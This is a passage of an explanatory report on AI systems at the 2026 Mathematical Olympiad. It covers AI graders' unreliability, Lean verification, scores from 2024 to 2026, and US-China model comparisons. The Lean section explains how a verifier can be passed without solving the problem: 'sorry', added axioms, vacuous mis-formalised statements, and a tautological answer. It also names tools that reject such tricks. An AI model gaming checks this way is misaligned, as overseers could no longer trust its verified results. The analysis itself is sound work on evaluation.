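Each of the three NVIDIA models had given this worthless proof full marks in all eight of its judgments. The 24 judgments were clearly not independent, because if they had been, and each had a 50% chance of catching the error, the chance of all of them missing it would have been about 1 in 17 million.

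These error rates apply to this set of proofs, many of which were difficult and had high scores. They are also imprecise because the proofs came from only 30 problems. The 95% interval for the 17.0% figure runs from 6.5% to 27.9%.

### The gap between AI and official marks

When NVIDIA's time in the contest ran out, its own verifiers rated its six proofs at about 32 points. The outside jury, which marked them after the contest, also gave them about 32, while the official graders gave them 30.

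The scores differed only on Problems 3 and 6, which together earned two points from the official graders and about four from the AI graders. Both groups gave full marks on the other four problems.

Moshkov and colleagues attribute the gap to a blind spot the models share, because two separate sets of AI graders made the same error. Another possible cause is that neither set had the official marking scheme. A marker without it can see that a proof is incomplete but has to guess how many points the finished part is worth. The mathematicians who gave 4 points to NVIDIA's late proof of Problem 6 had no official scheme either, so they too may have marked it higher than the coordinators would have.

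### A test with planted errors

In October 2026, Ospanov and colleagues, most of whom worked at Huawei's Foundation Model Department, published a closer study of how well language models grade flawed proofs. They took correct USAMO solutions, chose a target mark for each and planted errors that the marking scheme would penalise, such as imprecise notation or an unjustified lemma. An error in a fundamental step lost more marks because later steps depended on it.

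The models marked the 48 solutions under two conditions. In one, they had a reference solution and the marking scheme. In the other, they had only the problem and the solution to be marked, as NVIDIA's verifiers did during the contest.

To measure agreement with the human marks, the study used quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance).

This kappa weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so one mark that is 4 points off counts as much as 16 marks that are 1 point off. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two human experts' marks had a kappa of 0.76. None of the 14 models in this comparison reached 0.70 even with the marking scheme, and the best score without it was 0.53. A few small models, including GPT-5-mini, did worse with the scheme because they failed to follow the reference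 solution and invented parts of their assessments.

For four models, the study also compared a simple vote with a new method called MABGrader. In the vote, a model marks each solution 16 times and its most frequent mark counts. A positive error means that the model was too generous:

| Model | Kappa, vote | Average error, vote | Kappa, MABGrader | Average error, MABGrader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.28 | +2.15 | 0.35 | +0.20 |
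| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.30 | +1.81 | 0.57 | −0.98 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.45 | +1.38 | 0.63 | +0.34 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.64 | −0.62 | 0.66 | −0.60 |

Three of the four AI graders were too generous, and DeepSeek V4 Flash was too strict. An error of 2.15 points per proof adds up to almost 13 points over six flawed proofs. At the 2026 olympiad, 13 extra points would have taken a student from the bottom of the bronze range to the gold cutoff.

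MABGrader makes the model consider marks that it would not have chosen at first. The model writes a justification for every mark from 0 to 7. It then acts as a judge and rates how fair these justifications are, on a scale that runs from 0 to 1 after conversion. The first eight of the 16 ratings cover each mark once. After that, the method always rates the mark with the highest value of

average rating so far + 0.25 × √(2 ln t / N),

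where t is the number of the current round and N is how often the method has already rated that mark. The second term is large for marks with few ratings, so one unlucky rating doesn't rule a mark out. The method greatly reduced the generosity of Kimi and Gemini, but it made Qwen too strict. It also needs a reference solution and a marking scheme, so a system could not use it on a new olympiad paper during the contest.

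These results look much worse than MathArena's, where the jury almost matched the human marks. This test was harder because graders had to find small errors planted in otherwise convincing solutions. MathArena also compared totals over many proofs, in which errors in opposite directions can cancel. The two studies' results for Gemini are close, however. In MathArena's study, Gemini gave Opus's paper 8 extra points, or about 1.3 per proof, compared with 1.38 here.

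The study's figures mostly concern partial credit, so they are more relevant to a rerun total of 30 than to a perfect 42. Newer models may also grade better than Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which are older than the models that solved the 2026 problems.

### What a Lean proof guarantees

Emily Riehl argued in Scientific American in 2025 that people should demand formally verifiable proofs from AI whenever mathematical accuracy matters, because a language model can produce an argument that only sounds logical. Once Lean has accepted a proof, nobody needs to read its steps.

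Lean can accept a file that doesn't prove the intended theorem. A user can skip a step by writing "sorry", which produces a warning instead of an error. A user can also add the desired result as a new axiom, or prove an easier theorem in place of the original. A program called SafeVerify rejects all three. MathArena uses a similar program, Comparator, for its Lean tests.

Such programs can't tell whether the formal statement means the same as the problem on the exam paper. For example, suppose that someone translates Problem 5 into Lean and forgets to require that x, y and the values of f are positive. The inequality

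(f(x) + y)/2 ≥ √(x·f(y))

then has to hold for y = −f(x) − 1 as well. With this y, the left side is −1/2, but a square root in Lean is never negative. No function can therefore satisfy the conditions. The claim that every function satisfying them has the form x + c becomes true simply because there are no such functions, and Lean accepts a proof of a few lines. The proof is valid but doesn't solve the olympiad problem. A translation that also required a proof that the functions x + c work would expose the mistake, because that part would now be false.

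When a problem asks for an answer, Lean can also accept one that only restates the question. Problem 4 asks for which angles θ Mulan can be sure of winning. A Lean version can leave a blank for the set of angles and require a proof that the set is right. A system could fill the blank with "all angles for which Mulan can be sure of winning", which is correct by definition. A person has to check that the answer is explicit, such as "180° divided by a whole number n ≥ 2".

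Translations by different people can also differ in difficulty. Myers (2025), in *IMO 2025 problem statements*, posted unofficial Lean versions of that year's problems and asked AI developers to use a common set. He wrote that developers who report Lean results without using a common set deserve criticism for making their results hard to compare. He exempted systems that use Lean only internally and submit an ordinary written proof.

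### AxiomProver's Lean solutions

A researcher gives AxiomProver a problem in ordinary language. The system translates it into Lean and develops a proof, and a separate checker verifies every step, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). NDTV lists Axiom Math's system among the four that scored 42 on the 2026 problems in Deedy Das's test.

Unlike Huawei's and RedNote's scores, this 42 doesn't depend on how generous or attentive a marker was. Lean gives no partial credit, so the score means that it accepted all six proofs, at 7 points each. A sceptic needs to read only the six formal statements and the definitions they use, because Lean checks the proofs.

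That saves a lot of reading, because Lean proofs are long. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* reports that the proof of Problem A1 had 652 lines and took 110 minutes and 7 million tokens. The proof of A3 had 1,333 lines, divided into 78 smaller theorems, and took 165 minutes. AxiomProver solved eight of the twelve problems by the end of the competition and the other four over the following days.

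A3 is a game in which Alice and Bob change the digits of a string, and B1 is a geometry problem. Axiom Math (2026) had thought both were out of reach, because AI systems had a poor record in combinatorics and AxiomProver had no geometry engine. The 2026 olympiad tested the same weaknesses with a geometry problem and two games (Problems 3 and 4).

Games are also easy to translate wrongly. In Problem 3, Xiang sees Liu's marks before making his own. In a correct formal statement, Xiang has a good reply to every choice of marks by Liu. If the translator reverses the order, Xiang needs a single set of marks that works against everything Liu might do, which is much harder. Lean can check a proof of either version, so it wouldn't catch this mistake.

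### Magenta's check of the statement

The system in Leang and colleagues' paper, Magenta, adds a step to catch such mistranslations. It divides the work among several language models:

1. A reasoner solves the problem in ordinary language and gives an answer.
2. A formaliser turns the problem and the answer into a Lean statement.
3. A statement judge compares the Lean statement with the original problem. It rejects a statement that omits a condition, changes a number or adds an assumption that makes the problem trivial. The formaliser then tries again.
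4. A prover writes a Lean proof, with the reasoner's solution as its plan.
5. If Lean rejects the proof, an error judge decides whether the mathematics or only the Lean code is wrong. It sends the problem back to the reasoner in the first case and to the prover in the second.

Leang and colleagues tested the statement judge by removing it. They used the 30 problems of the 2026 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), whose answers are whole numbers. If Lean accepts a proof but the answer is wrong, the formal statement can't have matched the problem.

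| | Proofs accepted by Lean | With the right answer | Accepted proofs with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the statement judge | 19 of 30 | 19 | 0% |
| Without it | 11 of 30 | 6 | 45.5% |

Without the judge, almost half of the accepted proofs certified a wrong answer. The system also got fewer proofs accepted, even though it no longer rejected any well-formed statements. Many of the mistranslated statements were probably false, so the prover wasted its attempts on them.

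The 0% is uncertain because only 19 proofs were accepted, and a true error rate of up to about 15% could plausibly have produced no errors. The test would also miss a distorted statement that happened to contain the right answer, and an olympiad problem that asks only for a proof has no answer to compare. Because the judge is a language model, Leang and colleagues call the result a "soft certificate". Lean guarantees the proof of the formal statement, but an AI grader judges whether that statement matches the original problem. This is easier than marking a whole proof, since the grader compares two short statements.

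Magenta solved all six problems of the 2026 olympiad using K2-Horizon-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, as its reasoner. Leang and colleagues describe it as the smallest reasoner reported to have done so. The complete system is much larger, because its formaliser has 32 billion parameters and both judges run on DeepSeek V4 Flash, which is larger still.

Feedback from Lean was essential to the result. The reasoner had to correct its mathematics an average of 5.7 times per problem. When Leang and colleagues replaced the corrections with 8 to 16 fresh attempts at each problem, the system solved only one of the six problems.

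The written solutions did not always match the proofs that Lean had accepted. A formal proof can contain a step that the written solution leaves out. Leang and colleagues therefore added a final judge, K2-Horizon-375B, which returns a solution as incomplete if the written version and the formal proof don't support the same conclusion. They report that the written solutions became much more complete. IMO coordinators mark the written solutions, so a system could score less than 42 even if Lean accepts all six of its proofs.

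## AI results at the olympiad from 2024 to 2026

The best AI score at the olympiad was 28 points in 2024, 35 in 2025 and 42 in 2026. Over those two years, the leading systems moved from formal proofs that could take days to ordinary written proofs finished within the students' time limit. The scores are an imprecise measure of progress because each year's exam had a different mix of easy and hard problems.

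### 2024: formal proofs and up to three days

Google DeepMind ran two systems on the 2024 problems, AlphaProof for algebra and number theory and AlphaGeometry 2 for geometry. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean. It combined a language model with AlphaZero, a learning method that had mastered chess and Go without human examples.

According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), a version of the Gemini model first translated about a million problems into formal statements. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each one, and Lean checked the attempts, so nobody had to mark millions of them by hand. Training then reinforced the approaches that had led to valid proofs, which prepared AlphaProof for harder problems.

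AlphaProof kept learning during the contest. It generated variations of each problem and trained on its own proofs of them until it could solve the original. This helps explain why some solutions took so long.

AlphaGeometry 2 paired a language model with a symbolic engine, a program that works out what follows from a given figure. On Problem 4, which asked for a proof that two angles add up to 180°, it added a point E on the line from corner B to the centre of the triangle's inscribed circle, with ∠AEB = 90°. This created several pairs of similar triangles. It solved the problem within 19 seconds of receiving it in its formal language.

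Together the systems solved four problems, including the hardest on the paper, which only five of the 609 students solved. They failed on both combinatorics problems. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, and Joseph Myers, who chaired that year's problem selection committee, gave all four solutions full marks, for a total of 28 points. The gold cutoff was 29. One point of partial credit on either of the other problems would have been enough, but a system that aims for complete formal proofs produces little that could earn partial credit when it fails.

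The conditions were also much easier than the students'. People translated the problems by hand, and the systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on the others. They might have scored far less than 28 under the students' limit of 4.5 hours for three problems.

### 2025: ordinary language within 4.5 hours

In 2025, an advanced version of Google's Gemini Deep Think read the official problem statements and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, within the students' time limit. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, describe its use of parallel thinking, which means exploring several solutions at once and combining them. Google also gave the model a collection of good solutions to other problems and general hints for approaching olympiad questions.

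The IMO's coordinators gave it full marks on Problems 1 to 5 and nothing on Problem 6. OpenAI's own markers gave its experimental model the same marks. Both totals were 35, the gold cutoff that year, so losing one point would have reduced either result to silver.

Problem 6 is to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can be placed on a 2025 × 2025 grid so that exactly one square in every row and every column stays uncovered. The answer is 2,112, well below the 4,048 tiles needed for the obvious plan of leaving a diagonal uncovered.

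On a 4 × 4 grid, leaving the diagonal uncovered takes six tiles, but five are enough if the uncovered squares are the second in row 1, the fourth in row 2, the first in row 3 and the third in row 4. One 2 × 2 tile then covers the middle, and four two-square tiles fit around it. Extending this idea to the large grid is hard, and proving that no arrangement uses fewer tiles is harder.

Formal systems reached a similar level that year. *Aristotle* (2025) presents a system that produced Lean-checked solutions to the first five problems. People translated the six problem statements into Lean by hand, but the system itself formalised all the lemmas in its proofs.

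ByteDance's Seed-Prover also worked in Lean, and for Problems 3 and 4 it needed the setting that uses the most compute. *Seed-Prover* (2025) explains that in this setting, the system collects lemmas it has proved and passes hundreds of the most promising ones to the final proof attempt. In choosing them, the system partly favors lemmas that its attempts rarely proved, because lemmas that are hard to prove are often the crucial ones.

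### What models on public sale could do in 2025

Google and OpenAI had used unreleased models. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested six publicly available models on the same exam. For each problem, a model wrote 32 proofs, then compared them in pairs in a knockout tournament to choose one to submit. Two human judges marked each submission, and each model's score was the average of four runs.

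GPT-5 did best with 16 points out of 42, or 38%, three points short of bronze. It came out after the contest, so it could in principle have seen the problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was available before the contest, scored 13.3, and the other four models scored 7 or less. One judge who looked through some of the rejected proofs estimated that the scores would have fallen below 10% without the tournament.

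GPT-5 cost about $54 per run. A year later, in Cline's rerun of the 2026 problems, the best answers from GPT-5.6 Sol scored 42 points and cost $3.23.

The low scores in 2025 came partly from how the models were used. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, put three of the public models into a checking loop:

1. The model writes a solution. Its instructions demand rigour and tell it to present partial results honestly if it can't finish.
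2. It reviews the draft and tries to improve it.
3. The same model, now acting as a verifier, lists the problems with the draft. It separates critical errors, which break the argument, from steps that lack justification.
4. In an optional step, the model reviews this list and deletes false complaints.
5. It corrects the draft and returns to step 3.
6. The loop accepts a solution that passes the verifier five times, and rejects one that still has serious faults after repeated corrections.

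Step 2 matters because Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens per request and almost always ran out on an olympiad problem. Asking it to continue gave it up to 32,768 more.

With this loop, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5 each solved the first five of the six problems. That is 35 points, or 83.3%, though Huang and Yang give the figure as 85.7%. For Problem 6, Gemini gave 4,048 as the minimum number of tiles. Its proof relied on the assumption that every tile lies either entirely to the left or entirely to the right of the uncovered squares in its rows. The middle tile of the 4 × 4 example is a counterexample, since the uncovered square is to its right in row 2 and to its left in row 3.

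The evidence for these 35 points is weaker than for Google's. Huang and Yang published the proofs, but they did not name an outside marker or say how many runs each solution took. In their first version, they also told Gemini to use induction on Problem 1 and coordinates on Problem 2. They later removed both hints and still got solutions, with more computation.

MathArena tested the loop better by running the public code on a university contest held after the code's release. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 57.7% alone and 94.5% in the loop, which would have moved it from 92nd to third place among 434 students. So much of what the public models lacked in July 2025 was a way to find and repair their own mistakes.

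### Between the 2025 and 2026 contests

Over the following year, several laboratories combined such loops with training in proof writing. In November, DeepSeekMath-V2, a model with open weights, scored 35 points on the 2025 olympiad problems. Shao and colleagues also used the same search on two other contests. The model earned 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, where the best student had 90, but only 73.8% on the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad.

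Much smaller models then got the same 35 points. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu et al., March 2026) presented an NVIDIA model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. Its total size is less than a twentieth of DeepSeekMath-V2's. Its search started with 128 proofs per problem, checked each one 64 times and ran for up to eight rounds. One of the paper's authors, a gold medallist at the 2015 olympiad, marked all the proofs except the one for Problem 2, which an AI grader marked because the model's long coordinate calculation was so hard to follow.

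SU-01, from May 2026, is the same size. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* reports 21 points on the 2025 paper when the model answered directly and 35 when it used a loop modelled on Huang and Yang's. Human experts marked the proofs from the loop and an automatic grader marked the direct answers, so the different marking methods may account for a small part of the gap.

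SU-01's attempt at Problem 6 relied on the false assumption that rearranging the grid's columns would not change the answer. If that were true, every choice of uncovered squares would need as many tiles as the diagonal, which the 4 × 4 example disproves. NVIDIA's audit later found the same kind of error in a proof that all its verifiers had accepted.

The 2026 US olympiad, the USAMO, was a more useful guide to how AI systems might do at the IMO in July, because its problems are about as hard as the IMO's. *Proof or Bluff* (2025) found that leading models all struggled on the 2025 edition. On the 2026 edition, SU-01 scored 15 directly and 35 in its loop, the latter matching the best result among the 340 students, whose median was 6. In June, another model, M3, scored 36 using a search that chose between finished proofs in a tournament.

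The strongest models scored higher. GPT-5.4 averaged 40 points (95%) in the human marks that Dekoninck and colleagues collected. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 41 (98%) under their AI grading procedure, according to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). Human experts gave the same model's proofs 35 points on the 2025 IMO paper.

The table lists the main results by the year of the paper, which for some systems is earlier than the year of the test:

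| Paper | System | Score | Language of proof | Time or search | Marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 28 | Formal languages, including Lean | Minutes to three days | Gowers and Myers |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think | 35 | Ordinary language | Within 4.5 hours per session | IMO coordinators |
| 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model | 35 | Ordinary language | Two 4.5-hour sessions | Three former medallists, for OpenAI |
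| 2025 | GPT-5 in MathArena's test | 16 | Ordinary language | Best of 32 proofs | Two human judges |
| 2025 | Huang and Yang's loop | 35 | Ordinary language | Until five clean checks | No outside marker named |
| 2025 | DeepSeekMath-V2 | 35 | Ordinary language | Up to 16 rounds of rewriting | DeepSeek's experts |
| 2025 | Nemotron-Cascade 2 | 35 | Ordinary language | Up to eight rounds | A former medallist, and an AI grader for Problem 2 |
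| 2025 | SU-01 in a loop | 35 | Ordinary language | Repeated checks and rewrites | Human experts |
| 2025 | Nemotron 3 Ultra | 35 | Ordinary language | 128 first drafts, then rewrites | Human experts |
| 2026 | Huawei's Celia agent | 42 | Written proofs, unpublished | Two contest days | Official, confirmed by the IMO's president |
| 2026 | RedNote's dots-note-3.0 | 42 | Ordinary language | A time limit of unstated length | IMO organisers, according to RedNote |
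| 2026 | NVIDIA's Nemotron system | 30 | Ordinary language | 4.5 hours per session | IMO graders |

### How much a score depends on the paper

Seven of the table's eight results on the 2025 exam are exactly 35, although the systems range from Google's best unreleased model to one with 3 billion active parameters. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (August 2025) explains why by comparing the problems using Evan Chen's difficulty ratings, on a scale where 5 is very easy for an olympiad and 50 is "brutal".

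An olympiad paper usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. The 2025 paper had five problems rated 25 or below and one rated 50. Only one other paper since 2000 had so many problems rated 25 or below, and only two other problems in that period were rated 50.

AI systems had already solved harder problems than the first five. AlphaProof solved one rated 40 in 2024, and in May 2025 Deep Think solved one rated 30 from that year's USAMO. Solving the first five therefore showed no new ability, and failing on the sixth, rated 50, ruled out only extremely fast progress. Any system that could solve the first five but not the sixth would score 35, however close it was to solving the sixth.

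Epoch AI did see progress in reliability. Google's and OpenAI's models each wrote five proofs without a logical gap, with only one submission per problem. That is an achievement for proofs that no computer had checked, but the models would also have scored 35 points if they had been considerably stronger.

One weakness of the argument is that the ratings describe how hard a problem is for people. MathArena's average marks for two models show how different the order can be for AI:

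| 2025 problem | Field | Rating | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | 1.8 | 5.0 |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | 5.3 | 3.3 |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | 6.8 | 4.0 |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Gemini did best on the problem with the second-highest difficulty rating and got only one point on the easiest. Problem 1 is about covering a triangle of points with lines. A person can see that one line has to run along a side of the triangle, and that removing it leaves a smaller triangle. Even Google's and OpenAI's unreleased models needed paragraphs of algebra for this step. The ratings correctly identify Problem 6 as the hardest, but they are a poor guide to how models will do on the other five.

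### Comparing the hardest problems of 2025 and 2026

The students' marks are another measure of difficulty, and they also cover 2026. The gold cutoff was 29 in 2024, 35 in 2025 and 29 in 2026, while the share of students who won gold stayed between about 8% and 10%. The 2025 paper was therefore the easiest of the three overall for strong students, despite its hard last problem.

The 2026 paper was closer to the usual pattern, with two hard problems, 3 and 6, that were within reach of the best students. Among just 30 students from five of the teams, eight got full marks on Problem 3 and ten on Problem 6. In 2024, only five students in the whole contest solved the hardest problem that AlphaProof solved. Measured by how many students solved it, that problem was harder than any on the 2026 paper.

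The last problem of 2025 also seems to have been harder for AI systems than any problem in 2026. Nemotron-Cascade 2, SU-01 and Nemotron 3 Ultra still did not get full marks on it eight to eleven months after the solutions became public. Several commercial models solved all six 2026 problems within days. The comparison is imperfect because the commercial models were stronger, and some might have solved the 2025 problem too.

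NVIDIA's scores on the 2025 and 2026 problems come from more similar systems. Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 35 on the 2025 problems with one model. The official 2026 entry added two versions trained specially for proofs but scored 30, because it failed on two problems instead of one. NVIDIA's system would seem to have become worse if judged by these totals alone. Harder problems may not explain the whole drop, because Moshkov and colleagues had to keep to the contest's time limit in 2026, and solutions to the 2025 problems could have been in the model's training data.

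Epoch AI's argument therefore holds up well. A system that scored 42 in 2026 might not have scored 42 on the 2025 paper, and scores rose from 35 to 42 partly because the 2026 paper did not end with a problem rated 50. The rise also reflects real progress, since the 2026 systems had to solve two hard problems as well as the four easier ones, an ability the 2025 paper did not test.

### How surprising a 42 was by July 2026

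By June 2026, two models had scored 40 and 41 on the USAMO, a comparable paper on which no student got more than 35. One of the models, Nemotron 3 Ultra, had open weights. These scores made full marks at the olympiad look like a smaller jump than the olympiad's own results did, where there was one official score of 35 and other systems had stopped at the same score for a year.

Combinatorics was the main reason to doubt that an AI system would get a perfect score in 2026. Both problems that AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 missed in 2024 were combinatorics problems, and so was Problem 6 in 2025. SU-01's one failure on the 2026 USAMO came from gaps in an argument about strategy. Problem 3 of the 2026 IMO, the stick-dividing game, also depends on strategy, and NVIDIA's entry failed on it. RedNote's and Huawei's full marks on this problem were less predictable than their marks on the other five.

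The difficulty of the 2026 paper was also unknown. Three problems in the 26 contests from 2000 to 2025 were rated 50, which suggests a chance of roughly one in nine that the 2026 paper would contain another. Without such a problem, it would have been reasonable in June 2026 to expect at least one of the leading systems to get full marks, but not to predict that Huawei and RedNote would be the first to announce it.

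## What the results show about Chinese AI laboratories

Ten months before Huawei and RedNote got full marks, the best Chinese models were clearly behind the best American ones on olympiad problems. The evidence comes from *Evaluation of Advanced AI Reasoning Capabilities in Chinese-Language Contexts* (2025), a University of Hong Kong study in which Jiang, Lu and colleagues tested 37 models released by mid-September 2025, 23 from Chinese companies and 14 from American ones.

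The problems came from recent IMOs, the Chinese Mathematical Olympiad and similar contests. Three people who had trained with the Chinese or Hong Kong olympiad teams marked the answers, one of them an IMO silver medallist. They marked a few practice answers first and then all the models' answers in random order. Correctness earned up to 10 points, in half-point steps, because most models could not solve the problems perfectly. The markers also rated how coherent the reasoning was and how original the method was. The table gives the results out of 100 for the top eight models and for DeepSeek-R1:

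| Model | Country | Correctness | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (Thinking) | United States | 48 | 48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | United States | 48 | 44 |
| o3 | United States | 36 | 38 |
| Claude 4 Opus (Thinking) | United States | 30 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | United States | 35 | 32 |
| o4-mini | United States | 32 | 32 |
| Qwen 3 (Thinking) | China | 29 | 28 |
| Step R1-V-Mini | China | 26 | 28 |
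| DeepSeek-R1 | China | 17 | 20 |

The top six models all came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Other American models did no better than the Chinese ones. Grok 4, for example, scored 19 and Llama 3.3 scored 9.

The study probably overstates the gap a little, because some of the Chinese models were old. It included GPT-5, which came out on 7 August 2025, but not DeepSeek-V3.1, which came out two weeks later. It also marked only one answer per model, without a harness. In November, DeepSeekMath-V2 used a large search to score 35 on the 2025 olympiad problems, four months after Google's and OpenAI's systems reached the same score.

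### Who entered in 2026

In the official scores from July 2026, however, the Chinese companies Huawei and RedNote scored 42, while NVIDIA, the only American company known to have an official score, got 30. This comparison leaves out Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, the three companies that led the Hong Kong ranking. They do not appear to have announced official scores for 2026, and it is not publicly known whether they entered.

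OpenAI and Anthropic probably stayed out of the official grading, at least with their best models. Their models scored 42 in several unofficial tests that month, and a company with an official 42 would have had good reason to announce it. Anthropic also had its own experts mark Claude Opus 5's proofs, which would have been less useful if IMO graders had already marked them. The olympiad may have become less attractive as a test. Deedy Das wrote that "the frontier of AI has officially moved well past IMO math", according to *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*, an AFP story published by GMA Network.

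Alternatively, one of these companies may have entered, scored below 42 and not disclosed the result. Either way, the official results rank three known entrants, so they can't show which country is ahead.

Neither Huawei nor RedNote had the reputation of DeepSeek or Moonshot as a model developer. If both could build a system that writes complete proofs for all six Olympiad problems, the necessary methods and skills are probably common among China's larger technology companies.

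The unofficial reruns support this. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 42 in Das's test, and DeepSeek V4 Flash reached the gold cutoff in Cline's test at a cost of 12 cents. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, the day of the students' second exam, so its training can't have included the solutions.

However, American models did at least as well as Chinese ones whenever a tester ran both under the same conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six problems in every rerun with a multi-round harness, while Kimi K3 solved them all in some tests and fell short in others. Part of the difference came from the software around the models. Zhang and colleagues found that with the harness HOA, Kimi K3 also got full marks on the 2026 physics and informatics olympiads and almost matched GPT-5.6 in chemistry. It had trailed on most of these contests with Codex.

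A good harness can therefore make up for a somewhat weaker model at an olympiad. Huawei and RedNote could have earned their scores with base models weaker than GPT-5.6 Sol or with models just as strong.

### Harder problems and other subjects

Two systems with 42 points can differ greatly on problems harder than the olympiad's. The research group Epoch AI collects such problems in its FrontierMath benchmark, where Tier 4 is the hardest level. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3 solved about 39% of Tier 4, while some models from OpenAI and Anthropic came close to 90%. This gap is the most direct evidence against parity in mathematical reasoning, since Kimi K3 and those companies' models all scored 42 points in Das's test. The comparison doesn't include Huawei's or RedNote's contest systems, which outsiders can't run.

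The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had found a similar pattern a few months earlier. In April 2026, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields. The table compares it with two American models on six of them, as percentages of tasks solved:

| Field | Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 97 | 92 | 100 |
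| Contest mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| Contest mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96 | 94 | 99 |
| Abstract puzzles | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32 | 46 | 71 |

DeepSeek's model beat Opus 4.6 and nearly matched GPT-5.5 on contest mathematics, but it was far behind both in the other three fields. The mathematics tests were too easy to separate the models, since all three solved more than 90% of the problems.

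To combine the fields, CAISI used a method from educational testing called item response theory. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

The method then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. CAISI converted the abilities to a scale on which 200 extra points triple a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 12, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks on which DeepSeek's model has a 50% chance.

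CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind, roughly level with GPT-5. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, the lag was only about two months. CAISI is part of the US government, which is competing with China in AI, but it chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, and two of them used non-public tasks. Its estimate is therefore more convincing than DeepSeek's as a measure of general ability. In contest mathematics alone, the gap was close to zero.

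RedNote also chose the benchmarks for dots3-note Preview, and even on these the model's results were uneven. DataNorth reports that it scored 80.4 on IFBench, a test of following instructions, against 62.2 for Claude Opus 4.8. On SWE-bench Pro, which tests work on real software, it scored 61 against Claude's 69.2. Its largest deficit on these tests was to another Chinese model, Kimi K3, which scored 76.5 against its 55.6 on Toolathlon Verified, a test of using tools.

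RedNote's comparison table also leaves out Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, although both came out before the preview, so it doesn't show how the preview compares with the strongest American models of that summer.

### A gap in months or in per cent

Estimates of the overall gap between US and Chinese AI varied widely in 2026. On 17 July, the day after Kimi K3 appeared, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) cited the model's win over Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in a test of front-end coding (programming the visible part of a website). Until then, US policymakers had relied on estimates that China was six to twelve months behind.

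The Epoch Capabilities Index, like CAISI's scale, uses item response theory to combine many benchmarks. In data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States. Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) used early test results to estimate an index score of 155.5 for Kimi K3, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2. The estimate places Kimi K3 between two OpenAI models released 4.4 and 5.3 months before it.

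This kind of lag is the time since American models reached the level that Chinese models have now. Another measure is how long Chinese models will take to reach the current American level. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, had an estimated score of 161. By extending the Chinese trend, scaling01 predicted that a Chinese model would match that score in March 2027. That would be a lag of 11 months by the second measure, which is compatible with a lag of five months by the first.

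Other estimates give the gap between Chinese and US AI as a percentage. The research firm Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from 9% in May, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3%. China Daily is a state newspaper, but the figure is plausible.

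Kimi K3's estimated score of 155.5 is 4.5 points below Fable 5's 160. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the gap represents about four months of progress. Expressing the gap as about 3% makes it sound smaller than it is, and percentages on this index mean little because its zero point is arbitrary.

The gap also did not narrow steadily in every field. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, by the Chinese company Z.ai (Zhipu), was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out, but similar overall to GPT-5.2 from December 2025. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned of a lag of up to nine months in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, and named export controls among the causes.

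These measures suggest that Chinese laboratories had caught up on olympiad problems by July 2026 but were still some months behind overall, and further behind on the hardest mathematics.

### Huawei's chips and the export controls

US export controls keep Chinese companies from buying NVIDIA's best processors, and Daily News presents Huawei's perfect score of 42 as a sign that advanced models can run without NVIDIA hardware. Huawei has not confirmed that its agent ran on its own Ascend chips.

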